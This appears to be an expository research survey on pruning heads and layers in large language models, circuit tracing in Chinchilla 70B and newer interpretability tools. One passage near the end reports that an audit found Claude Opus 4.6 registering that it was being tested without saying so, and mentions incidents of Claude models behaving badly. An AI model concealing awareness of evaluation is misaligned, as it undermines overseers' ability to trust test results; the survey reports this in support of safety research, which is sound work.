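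The removal test would have to use error on ordinary text, because the smallest and least trained models would score close to chance on most multiple-choice tests. Each model would also need its own complete training run, because checkpoints from one long run have different learning rates, the problem Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues identified in the quantization studies. Ideally the models would have the same number of layers and heads, like the two Pythia models, so that effects of depth aren't mistaken for effects of size. The largest run in the full grid would alone take nearly half as much computation as Llama-3-70B.

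Kumar and colleagues built this kind of grid for quantization, but with much smaller models. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues come closer in scale, with checkpoints that include four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. Removing heads from those checkpoints would give a first approximation with little compute, if researchers compared models at similar points in the learning-rate schedule.

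*Don't Drop Dropout* examines another influence, layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training. It includes a scaling analysis and notes that models trained this way tolerate losing layers better, even without retraining. Two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, could therefore have different prunable fractions.

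## How the answer depends on the task

The fraction of a model's attention heads that can be pruned depends on the task. In OPT-66B, the number of solved examples in the prompt makes a modest difference. In other models, whether the pruned model has to choose an answer or write one makes a much larger difference.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Bansal and colleagues ranked OPT-66B's heads separately for prompts with zero, one and five examples, then compared the rankings for each task. The rank correlation averaged 0.39 between the zero-example and one-example rankings, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five.

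If $d_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s positions in two rankings of $n$ heads, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose one ranking puts five heads in the order A, B, C, D, E and another puts them in the order B, C, D, A, E. Most of the order is the same, but head A drops from first to fourth, and B, C and D each move up one place. The squares of these moves add up to 12, so the correlation is $1 - 72/120 = 0.4$, about the same as in OPT-66B.

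These correlations imply a moderate overlap. If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 48% of the heads in the top 30% of one ranking are also in the top 30% of the other, compared with 30% for unrelated rankings. Raising the correlation from 0.37 to 0.41 would increase this share from 47% to 49%, or by roughly 30 heads. The rankings for one and five examples are therefore only slightly more alike than the others. The correlations vary between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

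The correlations are surprisingly low, since each one compares a task with itself and some pairs of different tasks reached 0.44. Part of the disagreement may be noise, because Bansal and colleagues drew the examples at random. Comparing two runs with the same number of examples would show how much of it is noise.

They also looked for the tipping point at which accuracy begins to fall quickly when heads and MLP layers are removed together. With no examples, they put it at 70% of heads and 20% of MLP layers, where accuracy is down 5 points. With one example, it is at 70% of heads and 10% of MLP layers, down 6 points, and with five, it is at 60% and 20%, down 4 points. They removed heads in steps of 10%, so the tipping points for zero and five examples are only one step apart. But removing 70% of heads and 20% of MLP layers lowers accuracy by 13 points with five examples and only 5 with none,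 so the model does seem to need more of its components when it has examples to use.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

On most multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write anything. The test software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, and the model only has to rank the right one first. To write an answer, it has to produce a token, read it back and continue, so one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step is 99% reliable and any error is fatal, the chance of completing 100 steps is

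$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* explains that pruning harms mathematics more than factual questions because errors compound over longer answers. Intact models finish a TriviaQA answer within about 16 tokens, while a GSM8K solution often takes up to 256. If each token were 99% reliable, the chance of getting every token right would be 85% over 16 tokens and 8% over 256.

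The paper's results let us check this explanation. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept after Liu and Liu removed attention from its top layers and rescaled what was left. The last column applies the per-token error rate implied by TriviaQA to 256 tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Six multiple-choice tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K | GSM8K predicted from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
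| Llama-3.1-8B | 1/4 | 98% | 87% | 73% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 1/4 | 98% | 95% | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1/7 | 99% | 94% | 79% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1/7 | 100% | 95% | 44% | 42% |

All four models keep nearly all of their multiple-choice accuracy and lose much more on GSM8K. But three of them do far better on GSM8K than they would if errors simply compounded from token to token, presumably because many wrong tokens don't make the final answer wrong.

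The largest gap in the paper comes from a different pruning method. When Liu and Liu used a version of Wanda to remove a seventh of Gemma-2-9B's heads, the model's multiple-choice average rose from 69.1% to 69.5%, but its TriviaQA score fell from 71.5% to 60.3% and its GSM8K score from 68.3% to zero.

These comparisons change both the subject and the format of the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* keeps the subject fixed by scoring the same MMLU exam questions in several ways, while removing one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, only removing one of the first few layers has much effect. When the model has to write its answer, removing a middle or deeper layer can also cause a large drop. Some of these drops may be formatting failures, since the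 scoring software can reject a correct answer because of how it is written.

### Why the ranking of options survives

He et al. found that the option letters usually aren't among the model's most likely next tokens. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.4%, while the word "The" has 60%. If pruning shifts most of that 60% to a meaningless token, a multiple-choice test still records A. But if the model had to write its answer, it would probably begin with the meaningless token.

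They also derive an approximation for how far pruning moves the whole set of probabilities. If $p$ is the original distribution, $q$ is the pruned model's, and $\Delta z$ is the change in each token's logit, then at the usual sampling temperature of 1

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

Raising every logit by 1 has no effect, because the variance of the changes is zero. If two tokens are equally likely and pruning raises one logit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the formula gives 0.5, while the exact value is 0.43. The probabilities move from 50% each to 88% and 12%. The variance gives more weight to likely tokens, so it mostly reflects changes that matter for writing and is a poor measure of changes in the order of unlikely option letters.

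With eight attention layers dropped, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs stayed fairly close to the intact model's at the first token, when both models had read the same prompt, but diverged sharply once each model was reading its own generated text. With four layers dropped, the model still solved a simple word problem about selling clips, but with eight it soon produced strings of digits.

He and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on three kinds of task. The retrieval tests measure how well a version of the model adapted for search matches queries with documents.

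| Average score | Intact | 8 attention layers dropped | 8 MLP layers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Five written-answer tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Thirteen retrieval tests | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |

The task can change which type of layer looks more redundant. On the retrieval tests, dropping attention layers does more harm than dropping MLP layers, the reverse of the usual result. He and colleagues describe retrieval as robust to pruning, but a loss of 5.5 points is substantial when the multiple-choice average hasn't fallen at all.

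### Long answers and lost abilities

Errors that accumulate over long answers may not fully explain why removing blocks hurts some tasks more than others. When Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks from Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell immediately on GSM8K, but also on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with short answers. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at first, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. They take this as initial evidence that deeper layers matter for reasoning, and not simply for producing many tokens. The evidence is limited because the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly. Guessing scores 25%, so the model had less accuracy to lose when it wrote out its reasoning.

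In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that pruning can destroy an ability. They gave models 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer, so earlier mistakes in the output could not explain a wrong answer. Removing a single block near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still greatly reduced accuracy. The same blocks tended to matter for GSM8K. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one block caused many more unbalanced parentheses in code. The text often stayed fluent at the points where scores on mathematics and code fell most.

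Retraining didn't close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the blocks from several models and trained them on answers generated by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on written ones. Even after full training on GSM8K-style problems, it scored 51.5% on GSM8K, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Much longer training may not restore the ability either. Shrestha and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half of its blocks removed by NVIDIA. After about 94 billion tokens of distillation and some fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, or 49% of their baseline for that model. They treat this result as only suggestive, and NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned version scored 71.1%.

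Single heads can also matter a lot for written mathematics. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* found that removing any one of a few heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B cut GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the layer's other heads had little effect. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In three of the models, removing one particular first-layer head brought accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, close to zero. Removing certain other heads raised accuracy, by as much as 16% in one subject. But Nguyen et al. picked the best of many removals using the same problems on which they measured the gain, so some of the gain is probably luck.

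### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models depend on much longer answers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed whole blocks from Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was near zero once a tenth of the blocks were gone. They also varied the limit on tokens written before the answer, from 512 to 8,192. The intact model improved as the limit rose, but extra tokens hardly helped when two or three blocks were removed. The pruned models often repeated the same doubts or deductions until they reached the limit.

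The effect of removing only one block is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe a collapse on AIME after a single removal, but also report that Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer reasoning with one block removed. A second model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. The loss of retrieval heads may contribute to such failures, since step-by-step reasoning relies on them to look back at earlier steps.

Larger reasoning models can tolerate a different kind of pruning. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) removes individual weights from models with up to 70 billion parameters. With 40% of its weights removed, a 70B reasoning model based on Llama still solved between 91.0% and 93.6% of MATH500, depending on which text guided the pruning. This shows that long reasoning can survive heavy pruning, but this method leaves every head in place, so the result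 doesn't show how many heads or attention layers a 70B model could lose before its reasoning fails.

Long prompts are a separate difficulty from long answers. Liu and Liu tested their pruned Llama-3.1-8B on tasks from LongBench, all of which use long prompts. Pruning lowered its score from 68.5 to 64.0 on classifying questions, which needs only a short label, and from 29.2 to 19.2 on summarizing government reports. These results fit the idea that longer answers suffer more. But one of the largest losses was on completing code, where the answer is usually a single line, so answer length doesn't explain all the losses.

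### What accuracy and perplexity leave out

Sok and colleagues chose which heads to remove either by attention to the first token or by Wanda, and the two methods also give different results on written answers and long prompts. The table compares them in Llama-3.1-8B with 12.5% of the heads removed. Higher scores are better except for perplexity, where lower is better.

| Test | Intact | Sink heads removed | Wanda's choice removed |
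|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 7.71 | 11.25 | 8.50 |
| Eight multiple-choice tests | 67.3 | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 70.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.6 | 32.9 | 27.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 49.1 | 44.5 | 15.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from a long prompt) | 10.8 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| GovReport (summarizing reports) | 30.2 | 23.7 | 19.1 |

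Wanda does better than the other method on perplexity and TriviaQA but worse on everything else. Someone comparing the two by perplexity alone would choose Wanda, even though it loses more than two thirds of the model's GSM8K score. The multiple-choice average can also mislead. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the same share of sink heads lowered that average by only 0.7 points but cut the GovReport score from 27.0 to 14.0.

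Perplexity can rank methods differently than accuracy does because it averages the error over every token, and most tokens don't decide whether an answer is right. Suppose one method raises the error by 0.4 on all 100 tokens of a solution. Perplexity rises by 49%, but the most likely token may be the same at every step. If another method raises the error by 5 on one crucial digit and doesn't change it on the other 99 tokens, perplexity rises by only 5%, but the solution is probably wrong.

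A model can also lose a whole ability while its perplexity stays low. Gromov and colleagues removed blocks from Llama-2-70B and briefly retrained the pruned models. MMLU accuracy fell to chance once 40–50% of the blocks were gone, but error on ordinary text rose slowly and smoothly until at least 80% were gone.

Accuracy also fails to show damage in other ways. OPT-66B scores so low on MultiRC, a reading test, and so near chance on BoolQ and WSC that its scores have little room to fall. Its MultiRC and WSC scores were also erratic, rising or falling by up to 20 points when a single MLP layer was removed.

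Pruning can also change many answers with little effect on accuracy, because new correct answers offset new errors. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After pruning, it gets 12 of those wrong and 11 of the other 40 right. Accuracy falls by one point, although at least 23 answers have changed. Reporting how often the pruned and intact models give the same answer would reveal these changes. Comparing the probability of the correct answer before and after pruning would also catch damage that hasn't yet changed the model's choice.

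### What a prunable fraction has to specify

To interpret a prunable fraction, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model, including whether its developers trained it to follow instructions
- which components the researchers removed, what they put in their place, and what data they used to choose them
- whether they removed the same components for every input, and whether they retrained the model
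- the test, the number of examples in the prompt, and whether the model chose its answer or wrote it
- the loss they allowed, along with the intact model's score and the score from guessing

If the acceptable drop in score is two points, removing 12.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, chosen by their attention to the first token, stays within that limit on the multiple-choice average but exceeds it on TriviaQA, HumanEval and GSM8K. A better choice of heads might stay within the limit on all four.

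Zeroing 60% of the attention heads in OPT-66B, without retraining, lowered its average zero-shot accuracy on 14 English multiple-choice tests from 57% to 56%. A single ranking of the heads, based on those same tests, determined which ones to zero.

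## Tracing a circuit in Chinchilla 70B and what redundancy does to such work

To explain how a model produces a particular kind of answer, interpretability researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out that behaviour.

Most circuit studies have used small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. They wanted to know how the model produces the letter of the correct option in an MMLU multiple-choice question once it has worked out which option is correct.

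Lieberum and colleagues needed the 70B model because the behaviour doesn't appear in the smaller ones. With five solved examples in the prompt, Chinchilla 70B picked the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7B model did a little better (32%) when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match it to the right letter. Even when the task was only to pick the option that matched a given token, the 70B model was the only one of three sizes to beat chance.

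### Finding 45 components out of 5,200

Lieberum and colleagues first measured each component's direct effect on the logits of the four letters. A component that raises all four equally helps the model to answer with a letter but not to choose the right one, so they subtracted the average. If $d_i(\ell)$ is the direct effect of component $i$ on letter $\ell$, its net effect is

$$n_i(\ell) = d_i(\ell) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}} d_i(k)$$

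Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the logit of A and 0.1 to the logit of each of the other three letters. The average is 0.3, so the head's net effect on A is 0.9 minus 0.3, or 0.6. A head that adds 0.5 to every letter's logit has a net effect of zero.

They averaged the net effect on the correct letter over 128 questions from six subjects in which the model does well. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The rest came from a long tail of components with small effects.

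To check the result, they used activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Suppose the answer to one question is B and the answer to a second is D. The model reads the first question, but the researchers give the 45 components their outputs from the second. If these components determine the choice of letter, the model should now answer D. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the accuracy that the model has when it reads the second question itself.

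The 45 components were shown to be sufficient only with outputs patched in from the intact model, and those outputs already include the effects of every earlier component. Lieberum and colleagues note that this kind of patching finds only a cross-section of the circuit. The 32 heads are 0.6% of the total, but the experiment doesn't show that Chinchilla could answer the questions with the other 99.4% removed. In the pruned OPT-66B, by contrast, the remaining heads did all the attention computation.

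### Heads that attend to the right letter

Lieberum and colleagues grouped the heads by what they attend to from the final token, where the model gives its answer. The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp.

| Group | What the heads mostly attend to |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter heads | The letter of the right option |
| Single-letter heads | One fixed letter, whichever option is right |
| Uniform heads | All four letters about equally |
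| Amplification heads | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The correct-letter heads include the head with the largest direct effect in the model. They copy the letter they attend to into the prediction, but something has to direct them to the right letter. Each letter comes before the text of its option, and a token can't receive information from later tokens, so the representation of "C" contains nothing about the text of option C.

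Other heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, solve this problem by attending from the final token to the end of the right option's text and copying information from there into the final token's representation. The correct-letter heads then use that information in their queries. The most prominent content gatherer, in layer 24, has a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it works through the correct-letter heads. Some heads may also work by elimination, since a letter's representation can carry information about the options above it.

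The part of the circuit that supplies the letters involves many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, and different correct-letter heads rely on different layers.

To find out what the correct-letter heads match, Lieberum and colleagues compressed their queries and keys, which are vectors of 128 numbers. After they subtracted the average, three numbers per vector were enough to preserve the heads' performance on ordinary questions. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions because four points can't all be equally far apart in fewer.

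They guessed that the three numbers encoded an item's position in a list, so that a query for "third item" would match the key of whichever label came third. If so, the labels shouldn't matter. Changing the punctuation between options, or deleting the introductory sentence, made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model itself did poorly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

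The list-position account is therefore only partly right. The heads also seem to use something specific to the letters A to D, perhaps because the model saw so many lists with those labels in training. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, but they found that names such as "item number" leave out details that matter when the prompt changes. We can learn a good deal from the circuit about where the information goes, but less about what it is.

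### What redundancy does to the search

In Chinchilla, most components have so little direct effect on the choice of letter that researchers can set them aside and study 45 closely. This makes the model easier to explain than it would be if every component contributed about equally to every answer. The number of heads that matter for a task may not grow quickly with model size. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, for the name task with Mary and John, has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters, and 32 of its heads supply most of the direct effect on the letter. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and the Chinchilla count covers mainly the end of the circuit.

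Redundancy also makes the important components harder to identify. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, the total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. When B was the right answer, patching almost any component lowered B's score instead of raising it, as expected. They couldn't fully explain this, but they suspect that backup components distort the results. They decided not to use total effects to shorten their list.

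An invented three-head circuit shows the problem more clearly. Head E finds the right option. Heads F and G both read E's output and copy the matching letter. When F and G are both present, each adds 2 to the margin between the right letter and the next best. When one is missing, the other adds 4. The rest of the model lowers the margin by 1.

| Heads removed | Margin | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
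| E | −1 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 0 |
| F and G | −1 | 4 |

Removing heads one at a time identifies E but misses F and G. Removing F and G together shows that the model needs at least one of them to answer. Measuring direct effects would also find F and G, since each adds 2 in the intact model, but it would miss a backup head that stays inactive until another head is removed.

Removing heads jointly takes many more tests than removing them one at a time. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and about 13.1 million pairs of heads, and testing every pair would still miss a function that three heads share. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to try, such as the method of Gong and colleagues. Single removals might be more reliable in larger models if the weaker repair that *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports for the name task also occurs in other tasks.

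### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The invented model also has two equally small circuits. E and F alone keep the margin at 3, and so do E and G. A researcher who deletes F first will see no change, leave it out, and then find that G is essential, while one who starts with G will find that F is essential. Each has found a set of heads that is enough to produce the behaviour, but neither set describes the intact model, in which F and G both contribute.

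The usual tests don't settle which circuit is right. Kadem and Zheng describe two tests that other researchers proposed in 2020. In the first, removing the components that an explanation names should do serious damage. In the second, removing all the others should do little. The circuit of E and F passes both tests, and so does the circuit of E and G. Kadem and Zheng point out that such tests assume each component matters by the same amount whatever else is present, which is often false in neural networks.

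Redundancy can quickly increase the number of possible circuits. If a behaviour takes $k$ steps and any one of $m$ interchangeable heads can do each step, there are $m^k$ smallest circuits. Ten steps with two heads each would give 1,024. Real heads are rarely exact substitutes, so some of these circuits would work better than others, but several might perform so similarly that the search method or the test prompts would determine which one was found.

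A more useful description would list F and G together, along with how each behaves when the other is missing. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small is described this way, with the backup heads included. This makes the circuit larger, and some of its heads do little in the intact model. Predicting what the model does on ordinary prompts may not require knowing about these heads, but disabling a behaviour does, because removing only the active heads could leave a backup that restores it.

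### Circuits in pruned models

Pruning a model before tracing it would leave fewer heads to explain, but the pruned model might not compute its answers the same way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, using its 26-head circuit for the name task. They made 12 pruned versions, without retraining, by deleting 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the MLP neurons, chosen at random or by the size of their weights.

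The table shows five versions and the intact model. Each contribution is a percentage of what the same heads add to the correct name's lead in the intact model. A negative figure means the heads now favour the wrong name.

| Version | Accuracy | Name-mover contribution | Backup contribution | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by weight size | 51.4% | 9% | −2% | 23.4 |
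| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −9% | −60% | 140.1 |
| 50% of heads, by weight size | 45.7% | 0% | 0% | 41.2 |
| 30% of neurons, by weight size | 17.7% | −31% | −120% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | −9% | −44% | 102.1 |

The backup heads didn't take over in any of the 12 pruned versions, where their contribution was close to zero or negative. Pruning on this scale damages the backups' inputs or deletes the backups themselves, so backups that take over when researchers remove three heads may not do so after pruning.

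The worst result came from a version that kept all 26 heads but had 30% of its MLP neurons deleted by weight size. In that version, one name-mover head put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one. The head was still copying a name, but earlier damage had directed it to the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, which deletes the neurons with the smallest weights, but the attention measurements don't depend on it.

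Checking only that the heads were still there would have missed the failure. Perplexity is a poor guide too, since this version scores better on it than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random. The damage is clear from accuracy on the name task, which fell to 17.7%. That is the lowest score of the 12 and far below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the drop as modest.

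The experiment provides little evidence about well-pruned models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka wanted to know whether a pruned model can keep giving right answers by a different route, but none of their pruned versions did, and the highest score was 51.4%. They also scored heads by the size of their query weights, which was a poor guide to importance. Pruning 30% of heads this way deleted 10 of the circuit's 26 heads, while random pruning would have deleted about 8. GPT-2 Small also has only 117 million parameters. It is not known whether a large model that loses 40% of its attention layers with no drop in accuracy still uses the same circuits, and retraining after pruning could change them further.

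### Tracing features instead of heads

Work on the largest models now rarely starts from a list of heads. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one answer. The nodes are mostly learned features, patterns of internal activity that ideally each stand for one concept, such as "the capital of a country". The links show how much each feature contributes to later ones. To get the features, researchers train a second model to approximate the first in a less tangled form, as Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

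A link between two tokens can combine contributions from several heads, so two interchangeable heads would both add to the same link. This makes the graph less sensitive to duplication, but it no longer shows which heads contributed. Dormant backups remain a problem because a graph of a single intact run would likely omit a head that becomes active only after damage.

The first attribution graphs held attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so they could show that a head had moved information from one token to another but not why it had attended to the first. Such a graph of Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit would leave out the main step, which is how the correct-letter heads select where to attend.

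Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers added a way to explain attention in terms of features. Suppose the current token's representation is a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and an earlier token's is a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Leaving out normalization and whatever the features miss, the matching score between the two tokens splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,(f_i W_Q)(g_j W_K)^\top$$

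In a correct-letter head, the largest term might pair "the third option is right" at the final token with "label of the third option" at the letter C. The number of terms makes this difficult, since even 100 active features at each token give 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens.

Researchers also disagree about whether they need learned features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are already understandable enough to study directly. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in the MLP layers have short descriptions that help predict when they fire. If this is right, researchers could skip the second model when they trace MLP layers, but they would still have to work out what the heads do.

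Some of the largest research teams have stopped treating a full account of a model as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. The following year, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which Claude models behaved badly.

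The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes a token's representation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from that description alone. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

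These tools read the representation after the heads have written to it. In the invented circuit, the description should be much the same whether F or G supplied the letter, so interchangeable heads aren't an obstacle. For the same reason, the description can't show which heads are necessary. It may also be inaccurate, since the training rewards descriptions from which the representation can be rebuilt and doesn't directly reward true ones.
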